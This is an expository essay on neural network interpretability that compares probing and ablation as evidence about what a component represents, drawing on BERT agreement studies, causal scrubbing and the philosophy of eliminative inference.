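# Ruling Out by Ablation and Confirming by Probing in Neural Network Interpretability

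## What probes and ablations measure

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Many of its claims are about what a particular part of a network does, such as that one layer keeps track of whether a noun is singular or plural, or that a group of neurons registers negation. Researchers support these claims mainly with probing and ablation. In probing, they train a small classifier to read some piece of information out of a part of the network. In ablation, they remove the part, or the information in it, and observe what the network does without it. The two methods can support opposite conclusions, and researchers disagree about which deserves more weight, particularly about whether an ablation that changes nothing rules a part out more firmly than a successful probe rules it in.

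Probing has a longer history in language research than ablation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued what a classifier could extract from a layer, including syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. Researchers have disagreed ever since over what those results prove about the networks.

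English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so a model that completes *the boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies* has to choose *goes* over *go* by using the number of *boy* and ignoring *keys*. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT, a twelve-layer language model that learns by filling in masked words, does this. Their probes read the number of a noun almost perfectly in every layer. They then erased number at the subject noun, one layer at a time, and tested agreement again. Erasing it in the first eight layers made agreement worse, but erasing it from the ninth layer on did not, even though the probes had read number just as easily in those layers before erasure.

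Both measurements of the noun's position in layer 10 are sound, but they measure different things. The probe shows that grammatical number is still present there, while the ablation shows that the rest of the network no longer takes anything from that position that it needs for agreement. According to Lasri and colleagues, number has by then moved to the verb's position, mostly through other words in the sentence. Their probes at the masked verb fit this explanation, since they extract no number information before the first layer and nearly all of it by the middle layers. What remains at the noun seems to be a leftover copy, though few cases can be resolved this clearly.

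### Components, activations and features

BERT and almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, 768 in the version of BERT above. The list initially encodes only the token itself, and each layer then adds to its values. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention heads and small feed-forward networks, called MLPs, do the adding. Attention heads move information between token positions, which is how information about *boy* can reach the verb. MLPs work on each position separately, and their units are called neurons.

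A component is any part of the network that a researcher can measure or remove: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space. Its activation is the set of numbers it produces while the network processes an input. The weights, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends. If a layer's activation has 768 numbers, they are the coordinates of a point in activation space. A direction is an axis through that space, usually at a slant to all the coordinate axes, and the point's position along it is a single number that may track a property of the input. Directions matter because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated properties, while one property is spread over many neurons, as Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*.

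A feature is any property of the input that the network may represent and act on, such as grammatical number, part of speech, or the truth of a statement.

The claim that layer 5 matters for agreement differs greatly in strength from the claim that a particular neuron does, so the size of the component matters. Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, has 16 layers, 128 attention heads and roughly 131,000 MLP neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 of those neurons and one head capture the main channel through which the model handles agreement.

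### Training and scoring a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from a component's activations. To probe for grammatical number, for example, they run a large set of sentences with the subject labelled singular or plural through the frozen network and save the activation vector *r* at the subject noun's position in the layer of interest. They train the classifier on some of these labelled vectors and test it on the rest.

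The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

p(singular | *r*) = σ(θ·*r* + b)

where θ is a list of weights, one per coordinate, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Geometrically, θ picks out one direction, and the probe responds only to how far *r* lies along it. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might learn to work out the feature for itself, though others dispute that simpler is better.

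A good score is real evidence, and a little information theory shows of what. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosopher's attempt to make claims about representation testable, counts a probe as successful when its average loss on unseen inputs falls below some threshold. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the activation *h*, and H(Z | *h*) for what remains afterwards. The information that the activations hold about the feature is the difference:

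I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*)

A probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Z | *h*), so H(Z) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the activations *h* contain about Z. Suppose Z is grammatical number and singular and plural are equally common, which makes H(Z) one bit. A probe with a loss of 0.1 bits then shows that the activations contain at least 0.9 bits about number. A probe with a loss of one bit shows only that they contain at least zero bits, which is true of any activations, so a failed probe gives no upper bound on the information.

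A probe may score well partly because it learned the task itself, not because the model represents the feature. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on a control task whose labels are unrelated to the feature. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control label for agreement depends on the last token before the verb, regardless of whether the subject is singular or plural. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's score. A classifier flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels does well on both tasks, so its selectivity is low.

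### Running an ablation

To test a component by ablation, a researcher measures a behaviour on a set of inputs, overwrites the component's activation, runs the later layers on the altered value, and measures the behaviour again.

Yao and colleagues work with pairs such as *the key to the cabinet* and *the keys to the cabinet*. Their measure is the agreement gap G, the average of log[p(right verb) / p(wrong verb)]. In the fully trained Pythia-1b the gap is 3.48, which with natural logarithms makes the right form roughly thirty times as probable as the wrong one. They then define how necessary a component is as

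(G − G after ablation) / G

which comes to 1 if the preference for the right verb vanishes and 0 if nothing changes. An ablation that leaves the behaviour without measurable change is a null ablation. How close to zero counts as null is a matter of judgement and of sample size.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation, which Yao and colleagues use, substitutes the component's average over many inputs. This keeps its typical level but discards whatever varies from one sentence to the next. Resampling uses the component's activation on another, randomly drawn input, so the replacement is a value the network does produce.

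Activation patching is similar to resampling, except that the researcher deliberately chooses the other input. Millière and Buckner describe a model that reads "The capital of Germany is" while one component's activation is replaced with its activation from "The capital of France is". If the model answers "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depends on. Yao and colleagues do the same with *key* and *keys*, and consider a component more sufficient the closer the resulting shift in the verb is to the shift from swapping the noun itself.

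All these methods replace everything the component holds. To remove one feature and spare the rest, researchers project out a direction. Let *w* be a vector of length 1 along the direction that a linear probe has found. The edit is

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*

The product *h*·*w* measures how far the activation extends along *w*, and the formula subtracts that component. In two dimensions, with *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the product is 2, so *h′* = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *w*. The probe that supplied *w* now gives the same answer for every input. A new probe may still detect number along another direction, so Lasri and colleagues trained a new one on the edited activations, projected again, and repeated the process until linear probes failed. This erasure holds only for the family of probes that the researchers tried. They also removed random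 directions as a control, since any large enough edit might do damage.

Even a small ablation can have a noticeable effect. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), projecting out fewer than 1 per cent of the dimensions in one BERT layer, at a single masked word, substantially lowered agreement performance. Removing the subspace for nouns disrupted BERT's choice of subject but not its choice of verb, and removing the subspace for verbs did the reverse.

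### What it takes to carry a feature

A component carries a feature when it holds information about the feature in a form the network uses to produce the behaviour being studied. Philosophers writing on language models commonly divide this definition into Harding's three conditions.

The first condition is that the activations carry information about the feature, which a successful probe demonstrates. Millière and Buckner point out that ordinary probing is evidence for this condition only. They imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

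The second condition is use. Harding's test is to reduce the information about the feature, leave everything else in the activation unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model completing *the man with the children* gives *is* a probability of 99 per cent and *are* 1 per cent. If the ablation moves it to an even split, the model was using number. If the ablation moves it to 99 per cent *was* and 1 per cent *were*, it has disturbed tense rather than number. This report calls the requirement that effects fit the behaviour the matching constraint, and it is central to the argument that ruling out is stronger. The edit should also reduce the information for every plausible probe, not just the one at hand, and probes for unrelated features should give nearly the same answers as before. Harding presents these as ideals that real experiments meet to varying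 degrees.

Third, the component must be able to misrepresent the feature. Harding imagines BERT classifying *John danced waltzes across the room* as ungrammatical because it represents *waltzes* as a verb. A researcher could test that diagnosis by pushing the activation towards "noun" and checking whether the classification improves. A component with no information about parts of speech could not misrepresent a noun as a verb.

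Harding calls the three conditions building blocks of a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition and objects that tying representation to a particular task, as Harding does, makes the resulting claims less general. This disagreement matters little for comparing probes with ablations, since a standard probe gives evidence about information, an ablation gives evidence about use, and neither tests for error.

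### The four possible results

Each method can come out positive or negative. The table gives the most that each result shows by itself.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | Success: the feature is readable from the component | Failure: the feature is not readable by that family of probes |
| **Ablation** | Effect: the behaviour depended on the component in this test | Null: the behaviour survived without the component |

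A probe can fail to find a feature that is present. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks and probed it for a variable that the task being performed did not require. Linear probes did not detect the variable, but nonlinear probes decoded it reliably. As Lasri and colleagues note, a component cannot use a feature that is absent from it. Failure by every possible probe would therefore show that the component does not use the feature, but no experiment tries every possible probe.

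An ablation that has no effect can be similarly misleading, because layers that look dispensable one at a time may matter together. When Lasri and colleagues cut attention in any single layer of BERT, agreement accuracy barely changed. But when they stopped all tokens from attending to the subject noun across layers 2 to 8, accuracy fell by up to about 40 per cent.

Probing and ablation can each count for or against a hypothesis, although in the most famous disputes probing supplies the positive evidence and ablation the negative. In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute *a*² − *b*² (modulo 113), which it could do by squaring first or by multiplying *a* + *b* by *a* − *b*. Their probes recovered the two squares from the attention block with near-perfect accuracy but could not recover the sum or difference. This failure ruled out the second algorithm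 rather convincingly, because the same probing method had recovered the squares from the same place.

Ablation can also either count against a hypothesis or support one, sometimes within one model. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. Projecting out the directions that encode nesting depth did not reduce accuracy on their harder test sets, which counts against the hypothesis that the models rely on those directions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, which is evidence that they use it.

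Comparing a null ablation with a successful probe therefore varies both the method and the sign of the result. If the null ablation is stronger evidence because intervening on a network is more informative than only reading from it, ablations that do have an effect should share the advantage. If it is stronger because ruling out a hypothesis is more conclusive than confirming one, failed probes should share the advantage.

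## The case that ruling out is stronger

The best case for ruling out relies on a null ablation being a negative result, not on its being an intervention. If researchers check a consequence of a hypothesis about a component and find it false, the hypothesis is false too. Finding the consequence true doesn't establish the hypothesis, because the result is also consistent with every rival that has the same consequence.

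### Two forms of argument

Let C be a component and F a feature. The inference from a successful probe runs:

1. If C carries F, then F is readable from C.
2. F is readable from C.
3. So C carries F.

The inference from a null ablation runs:

1. If C carries F, then removing C disturbs the behaviour that depends on F.
2. Removing C does not disturb that behaviour.
3. So C does not carry F.

The probe argument has the form "if P then Q; Q; so P", which logicians call affirming the consequent. It is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. For example, a probe reads number at the noun's position in layer 10 of BERT, although the network has stopped using it there. The ablation argument has the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P", known as modus tollens. It is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion.

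Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find the invalid pattern in neuroscience, where researchers use artificial networks as models of the brain. They criticise the inference that a network does what the brain does because it correlates with brain data. The inference is valid if every network that correlates with brain data does what the brain does, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes this. People believe the converse, that a network which does what the brain does will correlate with brain data, and with that premise the argument affirms the consequent. The paper illustrates the problem with two clocks that have identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the time, but opening one would not show how the other works.

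Guest and Martin do not discuss probes, but a defender of probing faces the same choice. The premise "if F is readable from C, then C carries F" would make the inference valid, but layer 10 is a counterexample to it. The converse, "if C carries F, then F is readable from C", is plausible but doesn't make the inference valid.

They also describe how researchers count a network's successes as evidence that it resembles human vision but treat its failures as problems to fix. When a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon because of changes no human can see, researchers usually conclude that its training or design needs adjusting rather than that it is unlike human vision. An interpretability researcher does much the same by taking a successful probe as evidence of a layer's role, then attributing an ablation that has no effect to backup elsewhere in the network without looking for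 that backup.

A successful probe still has value. Guest and Martin say they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and they note that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Much good science has that form. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a successful probe cannot settle by itself whether a component carries a feature, whereas a null ablation could, if its conditional premise were true. The same is true of a failed probe, which also yields a modus tollens. An ablation that has an effect cannot settle the question deductively, because "removing C disturbs the behaviour, so C carries F" also affirms the consequent.

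### Three results behind the word "cannot"

Researchers may say that a component "cannot" carry a feature after any of three experiments, each of which rules out a different hypothesis.

| Result | Hypothesis ruled out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour survives the removal of C | The network needs C for the behaviour | C contributes, and another component can do the same job |
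| C fails to produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated | C is sufficient alone | C performs one step of several |
| Removing C disturbs the wrong behaviour | C is specific to F | C carries F along with other features |

In the attention experiments, BERT did not need any single layer's attention for subject-verb agreement, but blocking attention to the subject across several layers seriously impaired it. So the first result does not show that attention in those layers contributes nothing.

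To test whether a component is sufficient alone, researchers keep it and ablate the rest of the model. They usually do this with a circuit, a set of components that they believe performs a task together. A single component will often fail such a test for uninteresting reasons. For example, an attention head that copies grammatical number from the noun to the verb has nothing to copy if the ablation has already removed number from the noun. A circuit's success also doesn't show that every part of it is necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which applies formal statistical tests to published circuits, reports that deleting 20 per cent of the connections in two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

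Specificity matters because some components are necessary for almost everything. Zeroing the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, would ruin agreement along with every other ability the model has, so the failure would not show that the model represents grammatical number there. If removing a component leaves agreement intact but damages something else, such as tense, the component is not needed for agreement, and the damage suggests what it does instead.

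Of the three hypotheses, need is the closest to what carrying a feature requires, since a component carries a feature only if the network uses what the component holds. However, a network may use a component that it does not need. A null ablation directly establishes that the network did not need C for this behaviour on these inputs. Concluding that C does not carry F requires a further premise.

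### The matching constraint

That premise concerns the effects a component would have if it carried the feature. "Matching constraint" is a working name for it, not an established term. It requires the effects of a component credited with F to fit the behavioural profile of F. They should appear on inputs where F matters, go in the direction expected from F, and be small elsewhere.

The profile for grammatical number is fairly detailed. Erasing number at the subject should bring the model's probabilities for *goes* and *go* closer together, but it should have no such effect on *walked*, which takes the same form after singular and plural subjects. An ablation can fail to match the profile by having no effect where one is predicted, or by having the wrong kind of effect, such as changing the tense.

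The published constraint most similar to this one comes from research on consciousness. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) want to separate brain activity that merely accompanies an experience from activity with a deeper connection to it. They start from the fact that some experiences are more alike than others. For example, people experience red as closer to orange than to green. Their structural similarity constraint requires the neural substrate of colour experience to preserve these similarities, so the activity for red must resemble that for orange more than that for green. They exclude any brain area that fails this test, however well its activity correlates with colour.

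Fink and colleagues apply the constraint to a brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger (2009), who showed people eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in a standard colour space. When plotted in two dimensions, activity patterns from the visual area V4 formed a closed loop that resembled the ring of hues, but those from V1, an earlier visual area, did not. Yet colour was easier to decode from V1 than from V4, so anyone going by decoding alone would have chosen V1, which Fink and colleagues exclude. They suggest that V1 processes colour at a stage before colour is experienced.

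The parallel with ablation is partial. Brouwer and Heeger recorded activity and removed nothing, so the structural constraint compares patterns of activity, whereas the matching constraint compares effects. Both constraints use a mismatch to exclude a candidate without using a match to establish one.

A match is weak support partly because several components can have the same profile. If information about grammatical number passes from the noun through an attention head to the verb, removing it at any point along the way may produce the same errors. Fink and colleagues accept that brains present the same problem, since areas other than V4 might satisfy their constraint equally well.

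Simple profiles are also easy to match. Fink and colleagues warn that a very simple kind of experience, such as the feeling of up versus down, might have a structural match in any area of the brain. Grammatical number in English has only two values, which is about as simple as a feature can be. A match is informative when the profile is detailed enough that an unrelated component would be unlikely to fit it by chance.

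The choice of similarity measure affects mismatches as well as matches. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) examines a common way of comparing networks with brains by the similarity structure of their activity. It argues that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms as corresponding, and that nothing determines which measure is relevant. If so, a component might fail to match on one measure and pass on another, and a mismatch rules it out only when the researcher has good reason to trust the measure. Fink and colleagues concede something close to this when they call their constraint comparative, not decisive by itself, and say that better recording methods may force researchers to revise earlier exclusions.

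### Eliminating the rivals

Showing that one component does not carry a feature gives little evidence about which component does. To draw a positive conclusion from negative results, researchers need eliminative inference, which supports a hypothesis by ruling out its rivals. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, divides it into two steps, listing the possible hypotheses and using evidence to rule them out. If only one hypothesis remains and the original list included the true one, the remaining hypothesis is true.

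McCoy illustrates the method with Einstein's derivation of the equations of general relativity, as the philosopher John Norton reconstructs it. The candidates are equations that make a measure of spacetime curvature proportional to the matter and energy present. Einstein required the equations to keep the same form in every coordinate system, to agree with Newton's theory in the appropriate limit, and to conserve energy and momentum. Only one candidate meets all three requirements.

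McCoy argues that eliminating candidates is relatively safe, and that such arguments are vulnerable in their choice of which candidates to list. Norton advises making the list very large, so that one can be confident it contains the truth. McCoy replies that a list of every logical possibility would be useless, because the evidence would then support nothing beyond itself. The list has to be large enough but not too large, and McCoy finds no principled way in Norton's work to tell when it is the right size. John Earman, another philosopher of physics, gives more weight to developing alternative theories. On McCoy's reading, though, Earman's defence of the method is only pragmatic, and conclusions reached on that basis remain conditional on the choice of candidates.

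The philosopher Kyle Stanford named the historical worry the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and a later generation has then thought of a better one that fitted the old evidence just as well. For a long time, nearly every observation that supported Newton's theory of gravity would have supported general relativity equally well, but nobody had thought of it yet.

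Neural networks seem well suited to elimination. McCoy allows that the method works when the limits of the search are well justified, as in the search for a lost ship or aeroplane. A researcher studying Pythia-1b can list every part of it, so if a single head or neuron encodes grammatical number, it will be among the candidates.

But the list of hypotheses grows quickly once a feature may be spread over several parts. Pythia-1b's 128 attention heads form about 3 × 10³⁸ different subsets, and an activation space has infinitely many directions. A researcher who ablates each head separately and finds no effect has ruled out the hypothesis that a single head is needed, but not the possibility that six heads share the work. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* raises this worry about methods that test a proposed causal structure against a network. Researchers have to choose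 which hypotheses to test, and they may miss the actual structure if they choose the wrong ones. In the case of the transformer that computed *a*² − *b*², ruling out the algorithm that multiplies a sum by a difference supports the algorithm that squares first only to the extent that nobody has overlooked a third.

In a May 2026 talk, *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, Smeenk also considers how much a set of eliminations can establish, drawing on tests of general relativity since the 1960s. Smeenk describes eliminative inferences as local, in that they identify the best account of how quantities depend on one another within a limited regime, where different fundamental theories may still agree. Tests in other regimes can separate those theories, a relationship between tests that Smeenk calls complementarity. But a candidate theory has to supply the links between regimes, and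 the reasoning is fragile where those links are few.

The erasure experiments on BERT are a clear example of elimination. Erasing number at the noun in the later layers has no detectable effect, which could mean either that BERT has finished using the information there or that it never used it. Erasing number in the earlier layers does cause damage, which rules out the second explanation. Together, the results indicate roughly when the noun's position stops mattering, which neither could do alone. But the early erasures are positive results, as are the probes that find number at the verb, so even this example of elimination depends partly on positive evidence.

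### What a null ablation refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, about the instruments for instance, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set is false. Write H for "C carries F", E for a disturbance of the behaviour, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the auxiliary assumptions. The argument from a null ablation is then

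(H and A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → E
not E
so not (H and A₁ and A₂ and A₃)

This is still a valid modus tollens, but its conclusion is weaker. The assumptions are:

- **A₁, the removal succeeded.** C no longer holds F in any form that later layers can read.
- **A₂, nothing compensated.** No other component made up for the loss.
- **A₃, this component owed the match.** The behaviour depends on F, and the effects of F should show up when a researcher removes C by itself, which may not be so if the network spreads F across modules.

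A researcher who is 90 per cent sure of each of the three assumptions, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure that all three hold. Even though the inference is valid, the null result can therefore leave considerable doubt about whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false.

Defenders of ruling out can reasonably reply that scientists do not treat every test as bearing equally on every part of a theory. *Relevant evidence* (1975) gives the example of Kepler's laws. Observations of one planet's positions may test his first two laws, which describe the orbit of a single planet, but astronomers do not count those observations as a test of the third, which compares different planets. Similarly, researchers can test the auxiliary assumptions separately. They can train a new probe on the edited activations to see whether the feature is gone,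 and they can ablate suspected backups together with the original component. If these checks support the assumptions, it becomes harder to justify blaming one of them for the null result.

The position is most persuasive when the assumptions of both methods hold. Even if a probe reads F from C flawlessly and did not learn the task on its own, the network may not use what the probe found. Now suppose that an ablation removes F from C completely, that nothing compensates, and that the behaviour depends on F in the way the hypothesis requires. If the behaviour survives, the network was not using F in C to produce it.

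This advantage depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question were only whether C contains information about F, the flawless probe would answer it but the flawless ablation would not. Ablation is stronger here because carrying a feature includes using it. That is a good reason to prefer a null ablation when the dispute is about use, but not to think that negative results are better evidence in general. Real ablations also rarely satisfy all of these conditions.

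### Designs that try to reject hypotheses

Some researchers have designed experiments that could show a hypothesis about a network to be false. *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, describes one such method. The researcher states which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what each part computes. The researcher then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much of the performance remains.

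Suppose the hypothesis is that component A registers whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, and that another component is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activations on these two inputs should be interchangeable. The irrelevant component can take its activation from any input. The algorithm makes all these replacements together, working back from the output to the input. It uses activations from real inputs rather than zeros or averages because the hypothesis is that a component holds no relevant information, not that the network would run normally without it.

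Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The team hypothesised that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. On a scale where 100 per cent is the original model's loss and 0 per cent is its loss with shuffled labels, two partly specified versions of the hypothesis recovered 88 and 84 per cent. The full version, which also specified how all three heads get their information, recovered 72 per cent. The team concluded that the hypothesis was reasonably accurate but wrong in several subtle ways.

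A second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. After the team allowed information to flow along more paths, the figure rose to 86 per cent. The low score showed the team that the simple account was missing most of what the model did.

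In causal scrubbing, a null result supports the hypothesis and an effect counts against it, because the hypothesis implies that the replacements will do no harm. This reverses the usual roles, and it shows that a failed prediction is logically stronger evidence than a successful one, whether the prediction was of an effect or of no effect. If someone proposes that C is irrelevant, an ablation of C that has an effect refutes the proposal, while a null result is merely consistent with it.

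Passing the test is correspondingly weak evidence, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The method cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that omits components that suppress the behaviour, since scrubbing those may improve performance. Rejection is also difficult, because the replacement rule assumes that the hypothesis is exactly right, while in practice researchers accept hypotheses that recover less than the full performance. The team calls this an inconsistency in its approach.

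One of the developers later commented on the post that the core contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up such work a few months later. The developer suspected that few others had adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test, so it does not reject every explanation.

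Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, set out to reject the more specific hypothesis that language models contain detectors that respond to ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few units from a large set, in the hope that each unit tracks one property. Their data were pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word. The pairs covered 13 grammatical phenomena. They scored each unit by how much more active it was on the ungrammatical sentences, set the top-scoring units to zero, and compared the outcome with zeroing the same number of random units.

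They counted a phenomenon as confirmed only if it met three criteria in the same layer:

- **Effect on violations:** the ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than the random ablation.
- **Stability:** the probability of grammatical sentences hardly moves, and moves no differently from the random ablation.
- **Preference:** the ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, again by comparison with the random ablation.

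The table gives the number of phenomena, out of 13, that passed in at least one layer with a significant statistical test.

| Model | Effect on violations | Stability | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

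If Hardy and Padó had looked only at the effect on violations, they could have reported grammar detectors in all six models. Much of the elimination came from the stability criterion. In GPT-2, ablating the candidate units for subject–verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23, while random ablation lowered both by about 0.02. The units therefore affect the model's output, but they seem to influence the probability of sentences in general far more than they detect errors.

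The preference criterion is stricter than its description suggests. As Hardy and Padó compute it, a phenomenon passes only if ungrammatical sentences are more probable on average than grammatical ones in the ablated model. For agreement between determiners and nouns (*this book*, *these books*), the ablation in GPT-2 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and that of grammatical ones by 0.046. This fourfold difference was in the predicted direction and significantly larger than under the random ablation. The phenomenon still failed the criterion because the grammatical sentences remained more probable overall. A real but partial detector could fail in the same way.

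The study is therefore good evidence against a small group of units in a single layer that handles only violations, but weaker evidence against grammar detectors of any kind. Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have missed the right units, that the autoencoders may have merged those units into others, or that the detectors may be spread over several layers. They also ablated only the highest-scoring unit, to check whether grouping the units was the problem. Stability still mostly failed, so grouping is unlikely to be the cause, but their other explanations remain open.

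## The case for positive evidence from probes

Careful defenders of probing argue that a network cannot use information it doesn't have, so a successful probe establishes a necessary condition for carrying a feature. The probe also shows where in the network the information is present, and in what format. These defenders don't claim that the network uses whatever a probe finds in it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) define probing as estimating I(Z; *h*), the information that activations *h* hold about a feature Z. This quantity does not depend on what later layers do with *h*, so an ablation that has no effect cannot contradict a successful probe.

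### Information can only be lost

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory which holds that no calculation can add information about something outside it. For any function *g* of the activations,

I(Z; *g*(*h*)) ≤ I(Z; *h*)

If a singular and a plural sentence produce exactly the same activations in some layer, no later calculation that starts from those activations can distinguish the two sentences. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so the information about number in a layer as a whole can decrease from one layer to the next but not increase. A single position can still gain information from other positions, as the masked verb's position does in BERT.

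The theorem is also a problem for probing. Activations are a function of the input sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues show that BERT's activations contain exactly as much if no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption. So researchers who only want to find out whether the information is there know the answer before they train a probe.

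A probe can still be informative because it belongs to a limited family of classifiers. Rewriting a sentence in a fixed secret code preserves all its information, but a reader without the key can't understand it. The choice of probe family determines how much decoding is allowed. When a linear probe succeeds, the feature lies along a direction that a single weighted sum can read. Attention heads and MLPs start by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so they could read the feature in one step. When only a large nonlinear probe succeeds, the rest of the network might need much more computation to use the feature.

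Pimentel and colleagues conclude instead that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Their own experiment shows how loose the bound can be. They probed a multilingual version of BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, since its activations determine the word and the word determines the fastText vector. The English estimates were consistent with this, with 0.23 bits of uncertainty left after reading BERT and 0.39 after reading fastText. In Finnish the figures were 0.25 and 0.19, which contradicts the theory unless the probe failed to extract some of the information in BERT.

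I think both sides are right about different questions. The strongest available probe gives the best estimate of how much information there is, while a restricted probe shows how accessible it is. Pimentel and colleagues call this accessibility ease of extraction. They accept that many users of simple probes have had it in mind, and they recommend that future work define it rigorously. The number of layers in the probe is not an adequate measure, because even one hidden layer can represent very complicated functions if it is wide enough.

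### Existence claims reverse the asymmetry

"This network holds information about X somewhere" is an existence claim, so a single instance proves it. If one sound probe can decode X from one component on inputs it was not trained on, the claim is true, whatever the other components contain.

Ablations cannot show that a network holds no information about X. A researcher would have to rule out every component, every combination of components and every format. A null ablation doesn't rule out even one of them, because an ablation detects information only through its effect on behaviour. A network may hold information that it never uses, or that it uses only on inputs outside the test set. For example, BERT's later layers contain a leftover copy of grammatical number, so the claim that they contain no such information would be false however many ablations had no effect. Failed probes can't show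 that information is absent either, because a different probe might have succeeded.

Positive results in general have this advantage, not only those from probes. Erasing grammatical number at the subject in BERT's early layers damages subject-verb agreement, which also shows that the information was there. In special cases, a researcher can prove absence without probing or ablation. For example, a component whose activation is the same for every input contains no information about the inputs.

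This reversal matters when the dispute is about whether a model contains some information at all. Suppose a developer claims that a model has no internal information about whether a request is harmful. One good probe would refute that claim, but no number of ablations could establish it. However, many claims that information exists in a model are almost trivial, because the data processing inequality implies that any information the model's activations carry about the request was already in the input.

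### Readable from the wrong place

A well-known objection from neuroscience is that a successful decoder shows only that information is present. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish "representation", meaning any encoding of information, from "Representation", which requires the system to use it. Their example is the set of neurons in human visual cortex that respond most strongly to faces. Experimenters can decode houses, chairs and other objects from activity patterns across these neurons. If the activity doesn't help the brain recognise houses and chairs, it doesn't Represent them.

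Prince and colleagues also show that equally accurate readouts can rely on different units. They fitted two linear models that predict the response of a face-selective brain area from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. The models differed only in the constraints on their weights and predicted new responses about equally well. For each model, the team then removed the 1 per cent of AlexNet units it weighted most heavily and measured which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet became worse at recognising. The two patterns of impairment had a correlation of just 0.149.

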